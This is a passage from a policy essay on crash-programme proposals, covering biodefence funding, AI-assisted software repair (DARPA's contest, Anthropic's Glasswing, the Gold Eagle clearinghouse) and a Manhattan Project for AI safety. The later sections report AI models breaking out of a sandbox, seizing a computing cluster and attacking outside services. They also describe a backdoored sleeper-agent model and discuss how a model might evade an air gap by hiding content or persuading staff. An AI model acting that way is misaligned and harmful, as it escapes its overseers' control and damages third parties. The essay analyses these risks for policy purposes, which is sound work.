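Some of the commission's priorities did get money, mostly from emergency COVID-19 laws. In *The Athena Agenda*, the commission listed $500 million from a 2020 law for public health data and $1.7 billion from the American Rescue Plan of 2021 for sequencing. The 2021 law also paid to start a disease forecasting centre at the CDC. In September 2021, the White House allocated $2.7 billion to expand manufacturing of vaccine ingredients and supplies, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan*. But the laws responded to a pandemic that had already begun, and agencies could not count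 on the money continuing.

Regular appropriations grew more slowly. In the annual spending laws, Congress gave these amounts to the three main accounts for developing, buying and storing medical countermeasures:

| Fiscal year | BARDA | Project BioShield | National stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $597 million | $770 million | $705 million | $2,072 million |
| 2022 | $745 million | $780 million | $845 million | $2,370 million |
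| 2023 | $950 million | $820 million | $965 million | $2,735 million |
| 2024 | $1,015 million | $825 million | $980 million | $2,820 million |

The annual total was about $750 million higher in 2024 than in 2021, and nearly half of that increase only kept up with inflation. The commission wanted an extra $10 billion a year. The three accounts paid for much of what the commission cared about most, but the biodefence budget also includes research at NIH, public health at the CDC and military programmes. For fiscal year 2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution that held the accounts at about the same level.

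Congress also created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. The office was the closest the government came to a Mission Control for biodefense, but its job was to coordinate agencies and it did not control a large fund. It opened in 2023 and had almost no staff by early 2025, after the change of administration.

### The commission's account of progress

*The Athena Agenda* appeared in April 2022, so it covers only the first 15 months. Its most useful detail is on why earlier work had stalled. For example, the commission found that before COVID-19 only one of BARDA's 67 grants or investments was for antiviral drugs that work against many kinds of virus. One such drug, alisporivir, had shown activity against dengue, SARS and hepatitis C, but industry dropped it because companies doubted it would be profitable.

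Manufacturing was in worse shape. The health department had supported centres meant to make countermeasures quickly in an emergency. Quality problems at one, run by Emergent BioSolutions, disrupted vaccine supply in 2021, and by the end of that year only one centre was left. The commission wrote that the government had repeatedly failed at such partnerships over three decades, but it still recommended building more, after a review of what had gone wrong.

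The commission also copied long passages from the earlier report without updating them. It stated that the country had no integrated national centre for tracking and forecasting disease, then described the one the CDC had founded the previous August. The commission may have thought the new centre was still too limited to count. It also became vaguer about the deadline, still promising results by the end of the decade in some places but within the next ten years, or by 2032, in others.

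### Testing the 2030 goal

A decade without a pandemic would be only weak evidence that the threat had ended. The White House illustrated its economic case with a pandemic like COVID-19 every 20 years. If the chance is 5% each year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so a quiet decade would be the most likely outcome even if the government did nothing. A single pandemic, however, would refute the claim that the threat had ended.

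Testing capabilities makes more sense. Officials could count the viral families for which a vaccine candidate has passed a first human trial. They could also run an exercise in which scientists receive an unfamiliar but harmless virus and try to design and manufacture a vaccine against it. The White House wanted regular exercises of this kind. They could test design and manufacturing, but could not easily show that a vaccine protects people.

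Other priorities depend on people the programme could not command. Hospitals would have to pay for routine sequencing, states to share data in a common format, landlords to install filters, and patients to accept the vaccines. Ridge and George hoped that needle-free vaccines and more comfortable masks would reduce opposition, which is plausible for people afraid of needles but not for people who distrust the government. The programme would also depend on other countries, because an outbreak that starts abroad can spread widely before any American laboratory receives a sample.

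The commission's description of the danger was also one-sided, because it listed reasons for rising risk, such as air travel, urban growth and cheaper biotechnology, without weighing them against improvements in medicine, sanitation and nutrition since 1918. Some of its proposals could add to the risk. Developing vaccines for 26 viral families means more laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and the commission itself warned that more laboratories would mean more accidents. To prevent accidents, it proposed bringing aviation's safety culture into laboratories. I think this is one of its most important proposals, but the commission was vague about how to achieve it, mostly recommending research and annual reviews.

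As of October 2026, there is little chance of meeting the original goal. Neither the money nor the central management ever arrived, and in 2025 the health department cancelled much of its work on mRNA, the most useful platform for developing a vaccine in 100 days. We can't tell from this whether the programme would have worked with full funding. Even then, I doubt it could have changed enough buildings and health systems by 2030 to justify talk of ending pandemics, though it might have made the next one considerably less deadly.

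### Biotechnology and AI in 2025 and 2026

The next large request came in April 2025, when the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, called for at least $15 billion over five years. This time the main concern was that China would overtake the United States in biotechnology. Some of the spending would help biodefence, since a country with more biological manufacturing can make more vaccines. But a programme designed to keep the United States ahead of China is unlikely to pay for clean air in schools or cheap sequencing in poor countries.

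Advances in AI have created a new argument for biodefence, because AI systems could give people with bad intentions expert help that they would otherwise lack. Early evidence was fairly reassuring. In an experiment published in January 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked teams to plan a hypothetical attack, some with an AI model and the internet and others with the internet alone. They found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. But models have improved greatly since then. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI released models with stricter biological safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help someone without expert training.

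Those decisions were precautions. The size of the added risk is still very uncertain, because somebody with good answers to their questions also needs practical skill and materials to succeed in a laboratory. But the economic case for biodefence holds even if the added risk is small. If the $16 trillion figure is roughly right, an increase of one percentage point in the chance of a comparable pandemic has an expected cost of $160 billion, more than the commission wanted for its whole ten-year programme.

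AI probably changes which biodefence measures should come first more than it changes the overall case for biodefence. An attacker could choose or alter a pathogen to try to evade existing vaccines, so measures that work against unfamiliar pathogens, such as respirators, clean air and metagenomic sequencing, look relatively more valuable. The White House's 2021 budget instead put most of the money into medical products. AI can also help defenders. The commission wanted to train software to tell engineered DNA from natural DNA, which could help investigators recognise an attack and identify its source.

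One very cheap biodefence measure is to have companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer before shipping. The health department published voluntary guidance on this in 2010, and in 2022 the commission recommended requiring anyone using federal grants to buy from companies that follow good screening practices. The Biden administration introduced a rule along these lines in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and two months later his administration called for much the same requirement in its AI Action Plan.

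## Cybersecurity: the 2018 Moonshot and programmes to repair software with AI

Federal officials compared a cybersecurity programme to the Manhattan Project more than a decade before the Apollo Program for Biodefense. On 8 January 2008, after a string of attacks on federal agencies' computers, President George W. Bush signed a secret directive that created the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. That April his homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, promoted the government's plans at the RSA conference, a security industry meeting in San Francisco. CRN's *Chertoff Calls For Cyber Security 'Manhattan Project'* (2008) quotes him as saying "it would almost be like a Manhattan Project to defend our cyber networks".

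### The secret initiative of 2008

The initiative had a narrower aim than that comparison suggests. According to Nextgov's *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* (2009), Bush wanted to stop hackers and foreign governments from breaking into federal networks. Chertoff told his audience that the government had to secure its own systems first and would then share what it had learned. According to Route Fifty's *Chertoff outlines goals of national cybersecurity initiative* (2008), he also assured companies that the administration did not want to impose more security regulation on them. The government was therefore its own main customer, as it had been for the atomic bomb, and private networks would benefit only if their owners chose to follow its example.

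The budget was classified. CNET's *White House outlines secret cybersecurity plan*, citing a Washington Post report, described a multibillion-dollar effort that was the largest single request in one year's secret intelligence budget. This description is too vague to compare with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. One component was Einstein, a system for monitoring federal networks, which officials planned to expand despite protests from privacy advocates.

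In 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that "virtually everything" about the initiative was highly classified, according to *White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program* (Aftergood, 2010). Senator Joseph Lieberman, who later co-chaired the biodefence commission, asked about the homeland security department's part in it, and Chertoff replied that July. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested an unredacted copy of the reply, and the Department of Homeland Security (2009) took five months to release nearly all of it. Secrecy is a clear drawback in cybersecurity because companies cannot copy defences they don't know about.

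In December 2008, Chertoff said the administration had done "an awful lot in a relatively short period of time" by government standards (Mark, 2008, *Chertoff Praises Bush Cyber-security Efforts*). Outsiders could do little to check this because so few details were public. President Barack Obama kept the initiative and built his own cybersecurity plans on it, according to the summary the White House declassified in March 2010.

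### A "safe and secure" internet by 2028

The next big proposal was made publicly in November 2018, when the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, or NSTAC (2018), called for a Cybersecurity Moonshot. Its goal was to make the internet "safe and secure" by 2028 for government and critical services such as energy, banking, health care and transport. The committee wanted people to be able to use these services safely on the existing internet rather than a separate one.

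NSTAC admitted that success would be "less precise and measurable" than a moon landing. Its members saw some advantage in the word "safe" because they thought ordinary people would understand it and because it was ambiguous enough to start a national debate. That ambiguity may help a president to launch a programme, but it makes it harder to judge ten years later whether the programme has worked.

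The committee divided the work into six "pillars":

- Technology covered AI that assists human defenders, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, alternatives to passwords, and more secure mobile networks.
- Human behaviour covered public campaigns, modelled on those against drunk driving and forest fires.
- Education would address the shortage of security experts, partly through apprenticeships.
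- Ecosystem meant settling which companies and agencies were responsible for what.
- Privacy would keep personal data under people's own control.
- Policy covered the laws and incentives that the other five needed.

Some of these aims conflict. NSTAC wanted critical services to be able to attribute every action to a particular user, and it also wanted stronger privacy. It proposed to reconcile the two by making the system voluntary. But if many people declined to join, operators would still have to serve them by less secure means. Energy research in the 1970s also had conflicting aims.

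NSTAC proposed that a council of cabinet members, chaired by the President or Vice President, run the programme. Representatives of companies and universities would have more say than members of advisory bodies usually do. An executive director would manage the daily work and could help the White House budget office draft the government's entire annual budget. The committee was making a serious attempt to give the programme authority, because it knew that many earlier advisory bodies had recommended spending without controlling any.

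NSTAC gave no total cost. It wanted cybersecurity funding to exceed existing levels "by orders of magnitude" and to stay at wartime levels for a decade. The federal government was then spending roughly $15 billion a year on cybersecurity, so an increase of one order of magnitude would have meant $150 billion a year, and two would have meant $1.5 trillion, or about 7% of GDP. The committee is very unlikely to have meant the larger figure, so the phrase is better read as a call for much more money than as a budget.

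It did suggest ways to measure progress, such as how quickly the operators of critical services repaired known flaws. Two others it suggested are unreliable. Intelligence agencies might stop naming cyberattacks as the country's top threat only because another threat had overtaken them, and companies might report fewer serious incidents without having fewer.

By that measure, the country has been going in the wrong direction. In Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, the median time to patch a flaw that attackers were already exploiting was 43 days, up from 32, according to GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of such flaws. The study covers many kinds of organisation, so it is an imperfect test of the Moonshot's goal, but critical services are very unlikely to be safe by 2028.

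Two later developments resemble parts of NSTAC's plan, though the plan may not have caused them. In 2021 Congress created a National Cyber Director in the White House, with much less control over the budget than the executive director NSTAC had proposed. NSTAC had also recommended prize contests called Grand Challenges, each with a measurable and achievable goal, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began such a contest in 2023.

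### Lewis's case for steady funding

James Andrew Lewis's 2018 commentary for CSIS questioned whether a moonshot was the right model. Apollo took about seven years and the Manhattan Project three, and Lewis thought a cyber programme might match them if somebody could define its technical objective. But he called cyberspace the most complex thing people had ever built, and he thought choosing technologies to improve security across all of it was itself a hard research problem.

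He also expected more political resistance, because cyberspace has "entrenched interests fearful of any change". A cybersecurity programme would need banks and software companies to alter their products, whereas NASA could develop a moon rocket without asking them to. Other countries use the same networks, so the government would also have to decide whether to work with rivals such as China.

Lewis estimated that an effort equivalent to Apollo or the Manhattan Project would cost $50 billion to $100 billion, "about 0.3 percent of U.S. GDP". He did not say over how long, though the percentage fits a yearly cost. He doubted that Congress would make a long, expensive commitment to anything outside the Defense Department.

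His preferred model, the long American investment in science after Sputnik, cost $1.2 trillion by his count, with a peak of $70 billion in 1989. The money paid for basic research, new technology and the education of a scientific workforce. Similar long-term funding would help cybersecurity overcome its limited ability to put more money to use, because a field short of experts can train more of them if it expects the funding to last.

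The weakness of this alternative is that it needs even more of the political will that Lewis thought was missing. It would cost far more in total than a short crash programme, and legislators would have no set date for success to look forward to. The two models also overlap, since Apollo was part of the response to Sputnik. Lewis had not ruled out a cyber moonshot, since he ended by describing what a viable one would look like. He thought its chances would improve if planners could identify particular technologies with wide benefits.

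### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Automatic software repair is a plausible candidate for such a technology. DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, tested it in the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that used AI language models to find and repair flaws without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a research analysis of the contest. The systems worked on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and which companies build into many of their products.

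The organisers planted new flaws in real software projects written in C and Java. Because they knew where the flaws were, they could count how many each system found and check whether its repairs worked. The contest therefore had a clear, measurable result, which the Moonshot lacked.

In August 2024, 42 teams competed in the semifinal. Seven went on to the final a year later, where their systems examined 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the combined results:

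| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA has also published higher percentages for the final, with 86% of the planted flaws found and 68% repaired. These match a total of 63 planted flaws, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. By either set of percentages, the systems improved greatly in a year.

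The 18 real flaws are stronger evidence, because nobody had planted them for the systems to find. The teams produced repairs for 11 of the 12 flaws in Java but none of the six in C, a language that much of the oldest and most basic software still uses.

Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be repairing a flaw, demonstrating that one existed or assessing an automated warning, so this figure is not the price of a repair, though it is often quoted as one. The seven teams, which solved many of the same problems, spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct flaws they repaired, planted and real. A single good system might cost less per flaw, since it would not duplicate work. Even $6,600 is much less than the largest bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of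 flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Neither figure includes the cost of developing the systems. DARPA (2024) set aside $29.5 million in prizes for the whole contest, of which $4 million went to the winner of the final. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each supplied over $1 million in credits for their AI models, according to Axios. The prizes let DARPA fund several approaches at once and pay the most for those that worked. Teams that accepted prize money had to release their systems publicly so other defenders could use them.

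Getting a repair into software that people use is harder than winning a contest. DARPA therefore created a further fund of $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important open-source projects, and it tracked how they worked with the code's maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 flaws by the time the fund closed in March 2026. The fund therefore paid at most about $17,000 per flaw.

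### Rewriting old code

Engineers can remove some classes of flaw all at once instead of repairing each flaw separately. Programs reserve and release parts of a computer's memory as they run. In the languages C and C++, programmers manage much of this themselves, and their mistakes can let an intruder in. Rust, a newer language, checks how a program will use memory before the program runs and rejects most code that could cause such errors.

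The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed using AI to translate old code into Rust on a large scale. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) sets a target of 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030, for about $100 million, or a dollar a line. IFP cites estimates that memory errors account for around 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code. A temporary non-profit organisation would do the work in roughly four steps:

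1. It would choose libraries (reusable pieces of code) that many programs depend on but that have few people or little money to maintain them.
2. AI systems would translate each library and improve its structure.
3. Automated tests, and then human experts, would check that the new version behaved like the old one.
4. Staff would help the library's maintainers and users to switch.

Human review is the slow part, since a language model can write code faster than an expert can check it. The organisation would employ only tens of engineers, researchers and administrators. If 50 engineers worked for five years, each would be responsible for 400,000 lines a year, or about 1,600 per working day. Nobody could review that much code closely, so the plan relies heavily on automated checking. IFP expects AI to keep improving at this, and AI coding has improved quickly since 2025.

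IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, at an average cost of $4.8 million each time, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. The average cost of a flaw is then

$$0.005 \times \$4{,}800{,}000 + \$3{,}000 = \$27{,}000.$$

If 70% of flaws come from memory errors, saving $2 billion requires about 106,000 flaws of all kinds in the original code, or one per thousand lines. Mature libraries may have fewer. But even with a tenth as many flaws, the project would save twice what it cost, provided people used the new versions.

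Writing new code in safer languages is a cheaper way to get some of the same benefit. IFP notes that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of the flaws in Android, Google's phone software, over six years. Google achieved the drop mostly this way and left most of the old code alone. The method works for a company that is always adding code, but not for the neglected libraries IFP wants to start with, because nobody is developing them any more.

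Rust would also leave many flaws in place. In 2021, researchers discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library written in Java, and the flaw was not a memory error. IFP cites the case because only a handful of volunteers maintained the library, so it is evidence for supporting maintainers rather than for changing languages.

DARPA already funds research on automatic code translation through its TRACTOR programme. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes one of the programme's teams, which combines language models with mathematical methods for proving that a translation is correct. IFP's project, still a proposal in July 2026, would apply such tools on a large scale and persuade people to adopt the results.

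Progress towards the 2030 target is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of safety by itself, because a library can exist in Rust while most programs keep using the old version. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* predicts that full adoption of memory-safe systems will take decades. IFP would also track adoption, and it wants the government to favour safer software when it buys software.

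### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started a much larger search for software flaws, without government leadership. It gave about 50 partners, including makers of essential software, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because attackers could also use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

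Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 91% were real, but agreed with the severity rating in only 62% of cases.

The repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%, according to dashboard figures quoted by Openwall (2026). Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 most serious flaws, or 14%, so they were evidently giving these priority. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly, because they needed time to write repairs and were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports.

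Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number: maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably made repairs without announcing them, and the whole system was overloaded. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 repairs in Anthropic's detailed ledger around the beginning of September, while its dashboard showed 421. By then more than 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 repairs were for flaws in that group, they would cover only 26% of it. The 90-day period therefore can't explain most of the delay, although unannounced repairs might still account for part of it.

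Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, points out that the 202 repairs were less than 1% of the project's 26,153 findings. But most of those findings had not reached a maintainer, so the low share mainly reflects how slowly people were checking them. He also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the flaws it checked were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn findings than repaired ones. Withdrawn and duplicate findings together made up about 9% of the ledger, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure, though maintainers may reject more as they work through the rest.

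His evidence on severity is more damaging. Where the ledger had ratings from both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, but the maintainers only 51.3%. Exaggerated ratings can lead people who are short of time to deal with a minor flaw before a dangerous one. The security expert Bruce Schneier also criticised the company for withholding details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move".

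Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would put users of the affected software at risk. But outsiders then have to rely on the word of a company that benefits when people believe its model is unusually powerful. A public programme could have given independent auditors access to the unpublished findings.

### The federal clearinghouse

The government's own effort began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies and willing companies. Its staff would confirm that reported flaws were real, decide which repairs were most urgent, and coordinate scanning so that organisations did not repeat each other's work.

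The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the administration was bringing "a wartime footing to the cyber domain". But Gold Eagle has no budget like the Manhattan Project's. It uses existing authority and resources, and the order provided no new money for it. The President only told the budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting flaws.

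The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced software that sorts incoming reports and removes duplicates, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains. This could be quite useful, since maintainers waste time when several researchers with similar AI models report the same flaw. Maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them.

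Gold Eagle cannot order a company to repair anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Companies may also hesitate to report flaws. A lawyer quoted in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) warned that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. Companies deciding whether to take part would want lasting legal protection, but when Gold Eagle opened, the main protections for sharing such information were due to expire 11 weeks later, on 30 September, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

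Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. At the launch, the White House did not say how many repairs had been completed. The number of completed repairs, and the time from report to repair, would be a fairer test of Gold Eagle than the number of reports it receives.

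### Why repairs go uninstalled

Before owners can install a repair, somebody has to confirm the flaw, tell the right maintainer, and write, test and release the repair. If AI speeds up discovery but not the later steps, known but unrepaired flaws accumulate. For example, maintainers who can repair 100 flaws a month can keep up with 80 reports a month, but if AI raised this to 800, the backlog would grow by 700 every month.

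The number of published software flaws has grown rapidly. In the middle of 2026, an industry forum predicted about 66,000 for the year, but the count had passed 67,000 by mid-September, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). CISA is trying to improve the quality of the public records of these flaws. Cian Heasley, a security consultant, told IT Pro that a cleaner list "doesn't make anyone's patching backlog smaller".

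Owners often have sensible reasons to delay installing a repair. It may be incompatible with other software, or require them to shut down equipment that people are using. Some owners don't know they are affected, because companies often fail to document the open-source code inside their products. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an ARPA-H official as saying that health care organisations take 491 days on average to install a repair, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors. Even if a system like those in DARPA's contest produced the repair in 45 minutes, patients would still be exposed for well over a year on average.

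Finding more flaws can even increase the danger for a while. Researchers usually publish the details about 45 days after a repair becomes available, to give owners time to install it. But the median time to patch in Verizon's study was 43 days, so many owners are still exposed when the details come out. Keeping the details secret for longer would not necessarily help, because an attacker with a similar AI model might find the same flaw independently. (The July attack on Hugging Face involved AI agents that no human had told to attack it.)

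Repairs are much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the software. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it to repair over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Over a longer period, volunteers who maintain open-source libraries made fewer than 100 known repairs to flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The government has similar control over its civilian agencies' computers, because CISA can issue binding directives to those agencies. Trump's June order told CISA to use that power to speed up the agencies' defences.

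For everyone else, the government would have to pay for the later steps or require owners to complete them. It could fund maintainers to write repairs, help hospitals replace equipment they cannot safely update, and require suppliers to support their products for longer. Anthropic has begun working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers handle reports. Federal money for such help would probably prevent more harm now than another programme to find flaws.

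## A Manhattan Project for AI safety: the 2023 proposal and its successors

While DARPA and Anthropic used AI to find flaws in ordinary software, Samuel Hammond's proposal dealt with flaws in AI systems themselves. These are harder to repair because developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out the rules they follow. Hammond made the case in *We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety*, published in Politico in May 2023, and gave the details a week later in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation.

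Around 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weak" AGI in about 2040. By May 2023, they expected it in 2026. "Weak" AGI here means AI that can compete with a typical college graduate on most tasks. Hammond concluded that the government had no time for its usual procedures, such as long consultations on new rules.

### Five functions and three tiers

Hammond's project would have five functions:

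1. It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety procedures.
2. It would use the companies' expertise to build government data centres with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks.
3. It would compel the companies to work together on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in those data centres.
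4. It would let academics and other outside researchers study the inner workings of large models.
5. It would run a computing service on which the government could train models for its own use, without giving sensitive data to a company.

The Department of Energy or another civilian agency would be in charge. It would first sort the companies' work into three tiers, similar to the safety levels of biological laboratories. One condition concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model.

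| Tier | Work covered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work with existing models, including nearly all products then on sale | None |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Confidential disclosure, safety tests, outside audits, no public release of the weights |
| Red | The largest training runs and other high-risk research | Only in secure government data centres, under official oversight |

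Officials could use the amount of computing power in a training run as a rough measure of risk. If a new method produced the same ability with half the computing power, officials would have to halve the threshold. Companies have since sold many models stronger than GPT-4, so a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would put much of the industry's current work in the Orange or Red tier. Hammond wanted the tiers to stay flexible, but the only change he described was lowering the threshold.

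Hammond's proposal would have used more compulsion than the original Manhattan Project. Groves had to persuade DuPont to build the plutonium works, whereas Hammond would have forced AI companies into a joint venture with their competitors. His disclosure rules would have applied to every AI company under American jurisdiction. He did not name a law that would permit either measure.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed a version of the tiers, but wanted an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce them. Hammond thought the United States should start domestically. He pointed out that the idea for the atomic agency came from a 1946 American report, which grew out of the Manhattan Project. But the agency did not open until 1957, which makes it a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects AGI within a few years.

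### The San Francisco Project

The Salon article that proposed a "San Francisco Project" appeared the same month. Its author, a sociologist who studies technological change, thought a pause in AI development was politically infeasible because too much profit was at stake. Governments could instead try to make safety research catch up.

The article also explained why alignment might be difficult. Developers adjust a model until people like its answers, but many different goals could lead a model to give such answers in the laboratory. The author argued that most of these goals would not produce good behaviour in a much more powerful system acting in the real world.

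Hammond had a fairly definite organisation in mind, but the San Francisco Project could be a single air-gapped facility, a set of large grants to university laboratories, or a series of prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. Its author insisted only that the project stick to safety, so that it did not add to efforts to make AI more powerful.

The two proposals differ more on that condition than on funding or organisation. Hammond wanted the government to build stronger models in order to study them, and the San Francisco Project would probably have ruled that out. The condition would also be hard to apply, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and companies may then want to build more such models.

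The San Francisco Project was meant to be international, as was the project proposed in an online forum post, *An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence*. The post suggested that major powers pay for the research without controlling it, and that only early participants be able to use the discoveries immediately. This would give countries a reason to join, but if a discovery made AI safer, withholding it from other countries would leave everyone exposed to those countries' unsafe systems.

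### Learning from stronger models

Hammond expected that models too expensive to be profitable would show what AI could do years before companies sold anything similar. He asked for "several billion dollars" and compared this with the Manhattan Project's cost of $24 billion in 2023 money. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so $4 billion would have paid for a training run about 20 times as expensive.

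That lead would cost much more now. The AI company xAI has a cluster of 200,000 processors, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. At roughly $30,000 each, the processors alone would cost $6 billion, so several billion dollars would buy the government something like what one company already had in 2025.

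Companies now also hold back powerful models for a time and study them. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. Much of the early warning that Hammond wanted the government to create therefore already exists inside companies, and the difficulty is getting access to it.

Some useful safety research does not need an unusually strong model. Hammond liked the researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to deliberately train models to be bad, but thought it was too risky for a private organisation. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, a private company, trained a model to write normal code most of the time but to insert a hidden weakness when its instructions gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour remained after they applied the standard methods for making a model safe.

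Other problems may appear only in stronger models. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) explains that larger systems develop abilities and ways of reasoning that researchers did not predict. A weak model might also be unable to deceive its testers, in which case they could not use it to learn to recognise deception.

Strong models can also do some of the research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%. This is weak evidence, since it comes from two people and one problem. The problem also had a score that the models could try to raise, which much of alignment lacks.

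### Speed

The most obvious objection is that the project would create the danger it was meant to study. Company staff would do the work in the Red tier and help write a shared plan for building the most powerful models. They would learn how to build such models, and many would presumably take that knowledge back to their employers.

Hammond replied that AGI was coming unless the whole world cracked down on AI research, which he considered implausible, and that training would keep getting cheaper. He accepted that his project might jump straight to superintelligence, but he preferred to find out under controlled conditions, where researchers "might catch an unfriendly AI in the act". If alignment was as hard as the pessimists believed, he thought, either everyone would die regardless or the project would produce solid evidence for shutting AI research down.

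Those two outcomes leave out a third, in which alignment is difficult but researchers could solve it with enough time. In that case, the project would use up some of the time they needed. Suppose companies would build a dangerous model in 2030 and the project built one in 2027. Researchers would get three years of warning, but a dangerous model would also exist three years sooner. The project is worthwhile in this case only if, during those years, nobody outside it can use or copy the model and the model cannot escape.

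### Containment

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had worked together to break out of a sandbox, a software enclosure for testing. According to the Institute for Progress, they also took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked other outside services. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute later reported similar but less elaborate incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that another OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, an incident that became public in September.

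These incidents are strong evidence against relying on a sandbox, but weaker evidence against Hammond's air gap. Models in an air-gapped building might take over the machines inside, but they could not directly attack another company because they would have no outside connection to exploit.

An air gap would still have openings, because engineers have to bring in software and data, and researchers have to take out their results, or nobody would benefit from the project. A capable model might hide something in those results or persuade a staff member to help it. The July models also cooperated with each other, so testing one copy at a time could miss the behaviour that matters most.

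People might also steal the model. The Federation of American Scientists cites the consultancy Gladstone AI's judgement that no existing data centre or AI laboratory could prevent theft by a hostile state. The memo calls for a facility that meets RAND's highest security level, which would need new research as well as construction. Such a facility would take time to build, which is a problem for a project justified mainly by urgency.

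Hammond wanted academics to study large models, but reserved a top-secret subset of the data centres for the Red tier. Researchers without security clearance would therefore not see the models that most needed study. Letting more people in would make the work easier to check, but it would also make the models easier to steal.

The July attack also supports one part of Hammond's plan, the rule that companies must test dangerous models in a secure facility. OpenAI was already testing such models in a place with a route to the internet. The rule would have reduced that risk even if the government never trained a model of its own.

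### Whether the lessons would last

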